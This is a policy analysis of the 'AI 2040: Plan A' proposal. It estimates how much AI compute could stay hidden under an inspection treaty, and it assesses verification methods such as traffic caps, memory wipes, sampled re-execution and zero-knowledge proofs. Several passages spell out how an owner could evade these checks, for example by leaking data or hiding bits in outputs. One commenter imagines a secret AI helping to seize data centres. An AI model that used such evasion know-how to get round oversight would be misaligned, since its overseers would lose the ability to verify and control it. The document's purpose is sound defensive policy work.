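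Alexander suspects that the ban might make little difference because such models could disappear anyway. He puts the cost of training the latest ones at more than $100 million in 2026 and asks whether companies would still give them away if training cost $10 billion. Most are Chinese, so their future depends on a few companies continuing to fund them and on Beijing continuing to allow it.

The critic agrees that governments will probably restrict open weights soon, but sees no reason to help them. A medium-sized company can run an open-weight model on its own servers without sharing its data. He argues that even people who never do this may benefit, as they do from strong encryption. If many ordinary people use a private service, using it doesn't look suspicious, and anyone who later needs protection can switch to it.

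Publishing algorithms would replace only part of what open weights provide. A company with enough chips could use the published research to train a comparable model, which would make it harder for one government to control all the AIs. A small business couldn't afford to do that and would have to send its data to a whitesite.

Kokotajlo says that even without the ban, the plan would still be better than the alternatives. He expects terrorists would eventually use open-weight models to engineer pandemics, but thinks the defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. This is a frightening risk to accept in exchange for privacy. A larger allowance for private use inside whitesites would protect many of the same people without letting anyone remove a model's safeguards.

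### Limits on ordinary computers

Plan A doesn't require a licence for a laptop or phone. Alexander says an H100 costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices don't contain one. Linking many weak chips together is very inefficient. Even with proper AI chips, the largest successful training run across multiple sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's current phones and computers, too many for any government to gather in secret. But if AI caused an economic boom and factories made far more consumer devices, somebody might eventually obtain enough. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments under the plan would limit it with tradable permits, require the devices to use chips that can't train AI, or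 both. Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s even without a boom, so these measures could take effect during the plan's most delicate years.

The price difference between AI chips and consumer chips may not last either. If computing power keeps getting 30 per cent cheaper each year, the power of a $40,000 H100 will cost about $1,600 in 2035, the price of a good laptop. A consumer device with the same raw speed would still lack the fast connections that let thousands of AI chips work together, so regulators would do better to restrict those connections than to rely on price or speed.

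Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagree about the limits. One defends them by pointing out that governments might need them only if consumer computing grew very rapidly, which economic data should show. That is reassuring about the near future, but another reader would like to buy AI chips for home use if they were affordable, and more people would probably join them as prices fell. Such customers would probably prefer redesigned chips that could still run small models to permits that made every computer more expensive.

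### Adopting the restrictions without the safeguards

Alexander is less confident than the AI Futures Project that governments would adopt the whole plan. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the plan's ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, but not its requirement that companies publish their algorithms, which is meant to spread power.

Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, thinks it would still work fairly well if it were only partly adopted, and that verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. They could plausibly prevent a secret race, but that depends on governments keeping the transparency, which Alexander fears they will drop.

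The two governments have much better reasons to enforce some parts of Plan A than others. The United States will insist on inspecting Chinese data centres because it fears cheating, and China will insist on inspecting American ones for the same reason. But Washington gains little by protecting the privacy of people in China. Each government needs to see the other's research, but they could share it without making it public. Alexander says that including other countries isn't strictly necessary, because they can't do much with AI on their own.

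A commenter on the critic's essay makes a similar argument about any plan that governments and companies carry out together. The commenter argues that every version that spreads power has a nearly identical version that keeps it with the people in charge, who have an incentive to choose the second. Kokotajlo answers that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would still be much less dangerous than a single dictator, and that other plans have the same weakness.

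Congress could make the safeguards harder to drop by putting them in the same law as the restrictions. For example, the ban on open weights might expire if companies stopped publishing their research, and licences for whitesites might depend on independent audits of private services. A later government could repeal such a law, but it would have to do so in public and might lose the ban as well.

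## How much computing power could stay hidden

Plan A's ceiling on AI capability can be enforced only on chips that inspectors know about. If China or the United States hid enough chips, it could train an AI above the ceiling while everyone else obeyed the rules. AI 2040: Plan A expects inspectors to miss some chips, but argues that a covert project, meaning a secret AI programme run on those chips, would be too small to get far before 2040.

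### Finding 98.5 per cent of the chips

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that American officials could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's existing chips were in inspected data centres, and that Chinese officials could be equally confident about American chips. Each country could therefore hide up to 1.5 per cent of its own compute.

Suppose that 90 per cent of a country's compute is in data centres too big to hide, and that sales records lead inspectors to 85 per cent of the rest. They would find 98.5 per cent of the total. If the records led them to only half of the rest, they would find 95 per cent, and more than three times as much compute would stay hidden. These numbers are invented, but they show that the hidden amount depends heavily on how much compute inspectors find at the smaller sites. A government that planned to cheat would also choose to hide chips with poor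 records, so the missing chips wouldn't be a random sample.

Big sites are hard to hide even from people with no access to the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They saw that builders had demolished villages to make room for it, and they estimated that its AI equipment could draw up to 286 megawatts.

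Smaller sites are harder to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Epoch AI's search for data centres in the United States, where news reports and company documents are much easier to get than in China. Epoch AI says some sites are too obscure for it to find, and sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute. Its estimates of a building's cooling capacity, which help show how much equipment is inside, can be wrong by a factor of two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sensibly recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements.

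Outsiders don't know how many chips China has. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology and policy, describes two independent estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* One added up imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad, and the other started from what Chinese AI models would need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e, but ChinaTalk trusts the result only to within a factor of ten. When the total is that uncertain, nobody can confirm that they have found 98.5 per cent of the chips. American inspectors would therefore need the production records of Chinese factories as well as access to data centres.

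Auditors in the factories can count new chips as they leave, but not chips that left before the deal. If compute kept growing until 2029 at the rate Dean expected through 2027, a chip registry that began in 2027 would cover about four-fifths of the compute that inspectors had to find.

### How 1.5 per cent compares with 500,000 H100e

In one branch of its scenario, AI 2040: Plan A assumes that a covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project has 0.25 per cent of the world's compute. The 1.5 per cent figure is a share of one country's compute. The two figures agree if the cheating country has about 33 million H100e, a sixth of the world's total.

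China may well have less than that. Its share in *AI 2027* is 10 to 12 per cent, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States now has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The table shows how much each country could hide in 2029 if inspectors missed 0.1, 1.5 or 5 per cent of its chips. It assumes the United States has 70 per cent of the world's computing power, as in *AI 2027*.

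| Country's share of compute in 2029 | Total | Hidden at 0.1 per cent | Hidden at 1.5 per cent | Hidden at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, with 12 per cent of the world's compute | 24 million | 24,000 | 360,000 | 1.2 million |
| China, with a sixteenth of American compute | 8.8 million | 9,000 | 130,000 | 440,000 |
| United States, with 70 per cent of the world's compute | 140 million | 140,000 | 2.1 million | 7 million |

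Assuming that China could hide 500,000 H100e is fairly pessimistic, because that would be more than 2 per cent of its chips in the first case and nearly 6 per cent in the second. But the United States could hide 2.1 million H100e even if inspectors found 98.5 per cent of its chips. The same detection rate therefore protects China much less than it protects the United States. Chinese negotiators would do better to ask for a limit on the number of missing H100e rather than the percentage.

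At the efficiency of OpenBrain's network in late 2025, a project with 500,000 H100e would also draw 400 megawatts, more than the AI equipment at Huawei's campus. Newer chips would need less power, while Chinese chips would probably need more than American ones. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting a project that size on one site. Spreading it over many sites would make it less conspicuous, but it would also make it much harder to train one model on all the chips.

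### What smuggling shows about missing chips

Large numbers of chips already disappear from American records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median was about 3 per cent of the world's compute and a third of China's, and was larger than the whole covert project that *Plan A* assumes for 2029.

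Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined them. It began with chips that have gone missing or that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted on their way to legal buyers. These total nearly 300,000 H100e, almost nine-tenths of which comes from two cases. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. The result was about 530,000 H100e.

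The other method estimates how many chips Chinese dealers sell. Following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It multiplied the number of dealers by the sales per dealer and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, which gave about 700,000 H100e.

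Because so many of these inputs are guesses, Epoch AI ran the calculations many times with random values from each range and averaged the results of the two methods. Averaging gives a narrower range than either method alone, which is reasonable if the two methods have different errors. But both draw on some of the same cases and newspaper investigations, so the true range may be wider. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, gives a lower estimate of 452,000 H100e, which is well within Epoch AI's range.

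If all 660,000 H100e were still working in 2029 and inspectors found none of them, they would make up nearly 3 per cent of China's compute, assuming a total of 24 million H100e. That is almost twice the share that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. If smuggling grew as fast as the world's compute, China would have about 6 million smuggled H100e by then, twelve times as many as the covert project is assumed to have.

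But smuggled chips may be fairly easy for a treaty inspector to find. Smugglers have to deceive American suppliers and officials, but reselling the chips is legal in China, so buyers there have little reason to keep them in secret buildings. Well-known companies probably use some of them. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, left open whether the Nvidia chips used to train Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were in Thailand or had been smuggled into China. An inspector allowed into the large data centres of China's AI companies would find many chips that American customs officers had missed.

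Smuggling cases show that sales records often end before chips reach their final location. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. In one of Epoch AI's two large cases, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It hasn't been proven that the other 50,000 or so went to China. Comparing records shows that chips are missing, but locating them requires further investigation.

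Under Plan A, Beijing could order its companies to declare the chips they had bought from smugglers, and large numbers of missing chips would look suspicious. A government that wanted to cheat might prefer Chinese-made chips, which don't appear in American records. According to Transformer, Huawei expects to make 750,000 AI chips in 2026. American inspectors would have to rely on Chinese factory records for all the chips Huawei made before the deal, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't measure how accurate those records are.

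### Why a covert project might need more than a decade

AI 2040: Plan A predicts that a covert project would be slow mainly because it would have so little compute. Even if a government prepared well and began diverting chips before the deal, the plan estimates that the project would have about a thirtieth as much compute as each leading company had at the time. The project would have trouble getting new chips with inspectors in the factories, and trouble using the powerful AIs in legal data centres for its research because monitors would be watching for that.

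According to *Introducing Plan A*, the authors calculate that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage. The assumption used earlier for OpenBrain, that research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power α, shows what this estimate requires. If a leading company would need *T* years to reach some result, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would need

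*T* × 30^α

years. On the AI Futures Project's default timeline, companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030, about a year after the date of the deal. With *T* equal to one year, the covert project would take 30 years if α is 1, about 11 years if it is 0.7, and only five and a half if it is 0.5. The authors' decade therefore requires research speed to depend quite strongly on compute.

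This probably overstates the project's speed in one respect. During that year, a leading company would have kept adding chips and using its improving AIs to speed up its research. The covert project would get few new chips, and its AIs would improve more slowly.

The result also depends on which country is cheating. An American project with 2.1 million H100e would have about a seventh of a leading company's compute. At α = 0.7, it would need four years, compared with 11 for the smaller project. Chinese leaders could therefore accept the argument that the United States would be secure and still have good reason to worry about their own country's security.

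AI 2040: Plan A gives a covert project about a 10 per cent chance of secretly building an AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040. It gives the deal about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming much weaker by then. On these estimates, hidden chips are a serious danger, but a smaller one than the deal failing.

Hidden chips also wear out. A LessWrong commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believes that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed 11 years would have to replace nearly all its chips twice. Gentler use might make them last longer, but inspections at chip factories would still become more valuable every year.

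The AI Futures Project argues in the same discussion that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has powerful AI and enormous data centres. The chips might matter much more if governments had stopped AI development altogether. The commenter who raised the problem of worn-out chips thinks Plan A is more vulnerable than a halt, because a secret AI that was smarter than the legal ones could help its owners seize some of the huge data centres and robot factories that the plan allows. Under a halt, those wouldn't exist, so the AI would have to build its own army, and other countries would probably notice.

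### Better algorithms on the same chips

Hidden chips become more dangerous if researchers find ways to do more with them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that scientists will probably discover a far more efficient way for AI to learn, and that Plan A does nothing to stop them from publishing it. The plan's transparency rule would even require companies to publish such a method. A covert project could then build a dangerous AI on modest hardware. The commenter would rather limit the latest research to people with security clearances and make it a serious crime to pass it on.

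Keeping research secret might not help much against the most dangerous cheats. The commenter wants Chinese officials and researchers to work in American laboratories and Americans to work in Chinese ones, so both governments would soon learn about any breakthrough. Another participant points out that these two governments are the best able to hide chips. Each could secretly use the breakthrough while keeping it from everyone else. Secrecy would still protect against terrorists and small companies, and it might delay the discovery by slowing research.

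The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, by having companies rely mostly on larger training runs. A sympathetic commenter adds that small laboratories are unlikely to find a shortcut to superintelligence, because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, many improvements that help a leading company would do little for a much smaller project.

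This argument is weaker for a project with 500,000 H100e, which is small only by the standards of 2029. At the speed assumed for OpenBrain's network, the project could repeat GPT-4's training in about a day and a half and, in about two years, train the model that OpenBrain is planning in late 2025. Methods that work only in training runs that are very large by today's standards might therefore work for the covert project.

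Chinese companies have recently done well with relatively few chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said it had cost $6 million to train, when American companies were spending tens of millions. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours put China's best models about six and a half months behind America's, even though the United States had about 16 times as much compute.

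Better algorithms can't plausibly explain all of this. To make up for a sixteenfold difference in six and a half months on their own, they would have to make AI about 170 times as efficient every year. Several American companies also share their country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, which lets them copy abilities without repeating all of the research. A covert project could do the same to catch up with the legal AIs, but this would be little help in going beyond them, since there would be no better model to copy.

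DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, doesn't think clever methods are enough. In leaked comments to investors reported by Transformer, he said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. This supports the authors' view that compute matters a great deal. But the covert project in their scenario would have more compute than Liang said he needed.

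### How the decade changes with the pace of research

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose a covert project would need *h* times its present compute to build a dangerous AI with the methods of 2029. Suppose also that new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year. If its chips stay the same, the project will have enough compute after

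*t* = ln *h* ÷ ln *g*

years. With *h* = 30, it would only have to match what a leading company could do just before the deal. A value of 100 allows for some of the growth that the company would still have needed.

An example of a slow rate comes from the LessWrong discussion, where the AI Futures Project imagines a covert project that improves its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 between 2030 and 2040, while the rest of the world has stopped developing AI. The faster rates in the table are illustrative.

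| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time if the project needs 30 times its compute | Time if it needs 100 times its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times (10 times in a decade) | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1.58 times (100 times in a decade) | 7 years | 10 years |
| 2 times | 5 years | 7 years |
| 3 times | 3 years | 4 years |

The plan's estimate of a decade is reasonable if the compute needed falls slowly. If it fell by a factor of three every year, a covert project could be dangerous by about 2033, before the legal AIs had reached the ceiling. If only half of the progress, measured in doublings, worked on the covert project's hardware, the project would need six to eight years. If the sympathetic commenter is right that only a tenth would work, it would need more than 30 years. The project's timeline therefore depends more on how well new methods work on 500,000 H100e than on whether inspectors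 find 98 or 99 per cent of the chips.

Regulators would have to keep progress slow for many years. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that they could. The commenter tells a story in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use, but also smarter. American regulators are busy with complaints about biased models and data centres that harm fish, and companies in Europe and America copy the method before the regulators understand what has happened. The commenter thinks such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most. If progress started at a threefold improvement each year, that slowdown would again give the covert project six to eight years.

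The hope behind Plan A's compulsory publication was that it would weaken the incentive to race. But it may also attract researchers, who often like to publish their work. One participant reports that Dean, the team's hardware specialist, found this argument compelling when someone put it to him on a podcast. He reportedly agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

Some critics would rather limit the number of chips. One suggests building far fewer data centres than Plan A allows and letting algorithms improve as fast as they can with fewer chips. The critic thinks this could, in many cases, delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. It would also reduce the danger from a sudden breakthrough, which would be greatest in a world with huge numbers of chips and unusually poor algorithms. The downside is that people would have fewer AIs to work on alignment, medicine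 and everything else promised in Plan A.

Faster algorithms would also give investigators less time to find a covert project. Such a project needs staff, electricity and spare parts, any of which could reveal it. If investigators had a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each year, they would have a 65 per cent chance over ten years but only 34 per cent over four. AI 2040: Plan A predicts that detection will become much easier by 2040, thanks to better lie detectors and ways to check AI systems without exposing private data, but a project that finished in 2033 might be complete before these methods were available.

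## How inspectors would check what a data centre is running

Counting chips achieves little if a country can declare them and then secretly train a forbidden model on them. Under Plan A, inspectors have to show that the chips in whitesites run approved models and, unless the site has a training licence, train nothing. They have to do this without learning much else, because a data centre holds model weights, trade secrets and private conversations, and the inspectors work for a rival government.

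The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another party's actions. Inspectors can't tell what AI chips are doing just by visiting a data centre, because the same equipment can both train and run models and looks no different when it switches between them. The treaty chips in *AI 2027* solve this by blocking forbidden workloads, but superhuman AIs design them from scratch. Plan A needs equipment that people can build and add to existing data centres.

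A supplement to the plan proposes four methods. Inspectors could limit the data that passes between groups of chips, have the chips' memory wiped regularly, or record network traffic and rerun a sample of the work. Cryptographic proofs could follow once they become efficient enough. In July 2026 a self-described non-expert assessed all four on the forum LessWrong, and one of the supplement's authors replied at length.

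The reviewer wanted the methods to make forbidden training 1,000 times slower without slowing inference much. How much slowing is enough depends on how many chips the inspectors have missed. Suppose they miss a fraction *u* of a country's compute and make training *s* times slower on the rest. The inspected chips then add as much to a forbidden training run as the hidden ones when

*s* = (1 − *u*) ÷ *u*

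*s* is about 1,000 if inspectors miss 0.1 per cent, the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's range, but only about 66 if they miss 1.5 per cent. Beyond that point, a cheating government would get most of its training from hidden chips, and stricter checks in the declared data centres would achieve little.

### Limiting the traffic between racks

Data centres keep AI chips in racks, cabinets that can each hold dozens of chips. When many racks train a model together, each calculates how the model's weights should change and shares this update with the others. To answer a question, a rack only has to receive the question and send back the answer.

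Training involves far more traffic than serving users. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that, for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, a group of 72 chips would send and receive about a million bytes per second when serving users and about 100 billion when taking part in training.

Racks usually have two networks. A fast backend network carries the training updates, and a frontend network carries questions and answers. Plan A would physically remove the backend network. The reviewer notes that this wouldn't slow training much by itself, because the frontend network can carry roughly 1 terabyte per second for each rack, perhaps a quarter of the backend's capacity. The reviewer would therefore also cap the frontend at about 10 megabytes per second, a few times what a rack needs for text.

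For a model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, a complete update is about one terabyte (10^12 bytes). At 10 megabytes (10^7 bytes) per second, sending it takes 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. The uncapped frontend network could send it in a second. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, a run that had to send a complete update after every step would become about 10,000 times slower. The limit is less effective against training methods that communicate infrequently, and nobody knows how much less effective for the largest models.

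The cap does little harm to ordinary text services, although engineers would have to rewrite some software so that each conversation stays within one rack. Loading a model is more of a problem, since even an approved model with a trillion weights would take 28 hours to arrive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest having a server that the inspector trusts check the weights and then send them at full speed. Models that watch video or control robots are harder to accommodate. The supplement raises the concern that they need a lot of incoming data, and that an owner could use this allowance to load unapproved weights.

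An inspector who enforces the cap learns only how much data passes and when, so the method reveals very little. Its main weakness is that the inspector can't use traffic volume to tell an approved model from a forbidden one of similar size, or to detect a training run small enough to fit inside one rack.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the method on two servers with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second and image generation peaked at around 700. A cap of 1 megabyte per second therefore separated training from generation. But the monitoring software ran on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivially easy to fool. Rival governments would need the limiter to be a separate device that the owner couldn't reprogram. Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds prototypes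 for this kind of inspection, has tested one that uses dedicated networking processors.

### Wiping the memory

An owner who trained slowly enough might still stay under the cap. Inspectors could make this harder by having each rack erase its memory at regular intervals and reload only approved models, which would delete any training progress made since the last wipe.

Owners could lie about erasing a rack's memory, so the proposed method makes them fill it instead. The inspector sends a short random seed, which the rack uses to calculate enough numbers to fill all its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer, which is long enough to look up a number but not to recalculate it. If the answers are right, the memory had no room for anything else. The rack must fill all its memory at once, or the owner could move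 secret data from one part to another during the wipe.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports a first set of experiments, on a small Raspberry Pi computer and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Ordinary memory filled fairly quickly, but disks were very slow. The firm's one-terabyte disk wrote at its advertised speed for about 12 gigabytes, then slowed so much that filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. A system built around Nvidia's newer GB200 chips has about 15 terabytes of disk, so the firm estimates that wiping the whole system would take around 24 hours, or 43 minutes without the disks.

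The reviewer, who read the firm's figures as applying to a full rack, also calculated that a 24-hour wipe would leave more than 100 terabytes untouched. That is enough space for about 100 copies of the trillion-weight model. Disks also contain spare capacity that a computer can't normally reach, but an owner might be able to use it by rewriting a disk's control software.

The supplement's author replied that the disks could sit outside the racks. A rack would wipe its remaining memory in about 43 minutes, then quickly reload a model from a store of approved weights. The author also suggested using the old backend cables to connect the racks to servers controlled by the inspector, which would fill the memory with random data. That might reduce a wipe to minutes, but this is only an estimate in a forum reply.

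Even at 43 minutes each, frequent wipes would use a significant share of a rack's working time. One wipe a day would use 3 per cent, but about 840 gigabytes, most of a complete update, could pass through a cap of 10 megabytes per second between wipes. A wipe every six hours would reduce that to about 190 gigabytes but use 12 per cent of the rack's time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists wipes every few minutes among the aggressive measures that could probably gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. Wipes can't yet be that frequent because each takes 43 minutes.

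Wiping reveals almost nothing about the owner's work, which makes it attractive to rivals. But it is mainly useful with a traffic cap, because an owner with an unlimited connection could send a rack's secret progress elsewhere just before each wipe and fetch it back afterwards.

### Recording traffic and repeating a sample

To find out which model a data centre is running, inspectors have to look at what its traffic contains. They could install network taps, which copy everything passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a tap that sends the inspector only hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes if even one letter of the data changes. Processors from both countries check each other's results, so neither country has to trust the other's chips.

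The owner keeps the recorded traffic. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The owner can't substitute more innocent-looking data, because it wouldn't match the hashes. Another computer then runs the approved model on the recorded questions and checks whether it gives the recorded answers. If the answers differ, the data centre may have been doing something else.

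Repeating everything would require a second data centre, so inspectors would check a random sample. If they check a share *q* of all computations and the owner has falsified *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If inspectors checked 0.1 per cent of the computations, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching an owner who had falsified 1,000 of them, and over a 99 per cent chance if the owner had falsified 5,000. An owner who falsified only 100 would have a 90 per cent chance of going undetected, but even 1,000 false computations wouldn't help an owner much if each one is small. The reviewer thinks that checking 0.1 per cent would need about 1 per cent of a data centre's hardware, assuming the repeated work runs ten times less efficiently than the original.

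According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, if 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of the records are false, however large the data centre is. But 0.1 per cent of a billion computations is a million, so a treaty should limit the number, rather than the share, of false computations that could escape notice. Inspectors would then have to check more as data centres grow.

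Sampling deters governments that want to cheat secretly because getting caught once may lose them the whole agreement, whereas a hacker can fail a hundred times and try again. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a government can blame a fault when a repeated computation doesn't match, such as a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. With a million checks a day and one such error per million, inspectors would get one false alarm a day on average. The two countries would have to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, and he leaves most of that procedure open.

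Honest owners also need to be able to reproduce their results exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which may eventually change a word in the answer. The order depends partly on how many users' requests the chip processes together. Owners could record that number each time, or use software that always calculates in the same order. One participant in the LessWrong discussion notes that the AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use such software to train models. DeepSeek reports very little loss of performance, and Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5 per cent.

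Owners might also try to get data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could use filters, enclosures and jamming to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, which he considers much more realistic than stopping them completely. At 10 kilobits per second, sending a one-terabyte update would take about 25 years.

### Whose hardware repeats the work

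If the inspector supplies the computer that repeats the work, the inspector can see which program it runs. The reviewer feared that this might not be enough, because someone would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar program was training a model. The supplement's author replied that Plan A uses a list of approved programs and weights, so the inspector only has to confirm that the program is on the list. This is a good answer for data centres that only run models, but regulators would still have to examine each new program before adding it. Another commenter expects companies to stretch the definition of inference until it includes ordinary training.

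Keeping the owner's data secret is the bigger problem. The inspector's computer handles the owner's weights, code and customer conversations, and might have a hidden way to send them out. The reviewer cites an estimate that physical isolation could limit such leaks to kilobits per second for less than 1 per cent of a data centre's cost. At 1 kilobit per second, stealing the trillion-weight model would take about 250 years, but stealing a page of text would take about 20 seconds. A few pages might be enough to describe a valuable new training method or reveal a politician's private correspondence.

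The supplement accepts that this is a potential problem but treats it as smaller under Plan A, which requires companies to publish their methods anyway. That eases the concern about trade secrets but not the one about customers' conversations, which the plan doesn't intend to publish.

If the owner supplies the computer instead, the inspector sees only hashes and the owner's secrets stay safe. But the inspector can no longer read the program, so the owner might repeat a forbidden computation perfectly and pass the check. To address this, Daniel Reuter and colleagues propose what they call compartmentalisation. The owner divides the recorded traffic into separate jobs, each with its own input and output, and shows that every job stays below set limits on input size, output size and computation. Low enough limits should allow ordinary answers but rule out training.

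One of Reuter's co-authors gave an example in the LessWrong discussion. A job that involves a million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes) needs only about 2 megabytes of input, apart from the approved model, which stays fixed. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, would need about a million times as much data and computing.

An owner might try to split the training run into jobs of the permitted size. But each training step depends on the results of the last one, which aren't part of the approved model, so the owner would have to supply them as input. For a model the size of Kimi K3, those results would take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the input of a normal job. The owner would have to find a way to compress them a great deal before training would fit.

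The reviewer found the proposal promising but had not yet worked out whether it succeeds. The supplement's author is also enthusiastic, but doesn't see how it would prove that an owner was using approved weights. On its own, the proposal might therefore show that a data centre wasn't training a model, but not which model it was running.

Cankaya proposes a compromise in which a sealed room inside the owner's data centre would contain at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All three would repeat the sampled work, and nothing could leave the room until their verdicts matched. This would let the inspector check the actual program and let the owner see every message before it reached the inspector. Normally the messages would list only which hashes had passed.

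The room would still need extremely good protection. Leaking a few kilobits per second may be tolerable for an owner's ordinary racks, but Cankaya thinks that even a few bits leaking to the inspector could matter here. He argues that this level of protection is feasible because the room might hold only three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre. This arrangement is probably the best of the three for a treaty between enemies, but also the most complicated.

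### Proving a result without revealing it

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a sealed room. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose *C* is the calculation that a model performs, *x* is a question, *y* is the answer and *w* is the model's secret weights. The owner can prove that they know a *w* for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

without showing *w* to anyone. If the owner has already handed over a hash of the approved weights, they can also prove that *w* matches it. Most current systems still reveal the model's general design, such as how many layers it has.

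Producing these proofs takes far more computing than producing the answer. In the reviewer's experiments with very small models, producing a proof took over a million times as long as running the model. The usual conclusion is that the method takes far too much computing to be practical for now. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the overhead of existing systems prohibitive in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

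The reviewer disagrees, because owners would only have to prove a random sample. If a data centre used 0.1 per cent of its compute on proofs that each took a million times as much compute as the original work, it could prove one token in every billion. An owner could then falsify about a billion tokens before expecting to get caught. The reviewer first estimated that this would let a few gigabytes of secret data out of the racks, but that estimate counted only the tokens. A model also stores about 30 kilobytes of intermediate results at each step for use in later steps, and an owner who falsified a step could hide data there too, which raises the total to about 30 terabytes.

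The reviewer still doesn't consider that too bad. It is enough for about 30 complete updates of the trillion-weight model, far fewer than a normal training run needs. But it is also enough to copy the entire model 30 times, so this level of checking would do more to prevent training than to prevent theft.

The supplement's author liked the idea of sampling and admitted to having overlooked it, but consulted specialists, who raised another difficulty. A model's next token depends on everything earlier in the conversation. If the proof had to cover all of that, it would take about 10,000 times as much computation for a typical conversation of 10,000 tokens, so the owner could prove only one token in 10 trillion, which would be useless for most purposes. The reviewer replied that the owner could give the inspector hashes of the stored working notes at every step and then prove a single step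 from them. The specialists reportedly also expect new techniques to reduce the computation needed.

The reviewer's answer seems right in principle, since the hashes would tie each step to the one before it. Whether it is practical depends on how much effort it takes to prove that the notes match their hashes, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

The millionfold overhead may also be too high an estimate for larger models. Cankaya describes zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove the processing of 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 5 × 10^13 in all, which an A100 can do in well under a second. The proof thus took only a few thousand times as long as running the model. At that rate, 0.1 per cent of a data centre's compute could prove about one token in every few million,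 hundreds of times as many as the reviewer calculated.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because zkLLM proves a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, while the reviewer proved the chip's exact arithmetic. The reviewer found that using whole numbers cut the computation needed for proofs about tenfold but left owners some freedom to choose between possible answers. An owner could use this to hide about 0.3 bits of information in each token, perhaps a tenth of what a token can carry. A treaty might allow this leak if it also capped traffic.

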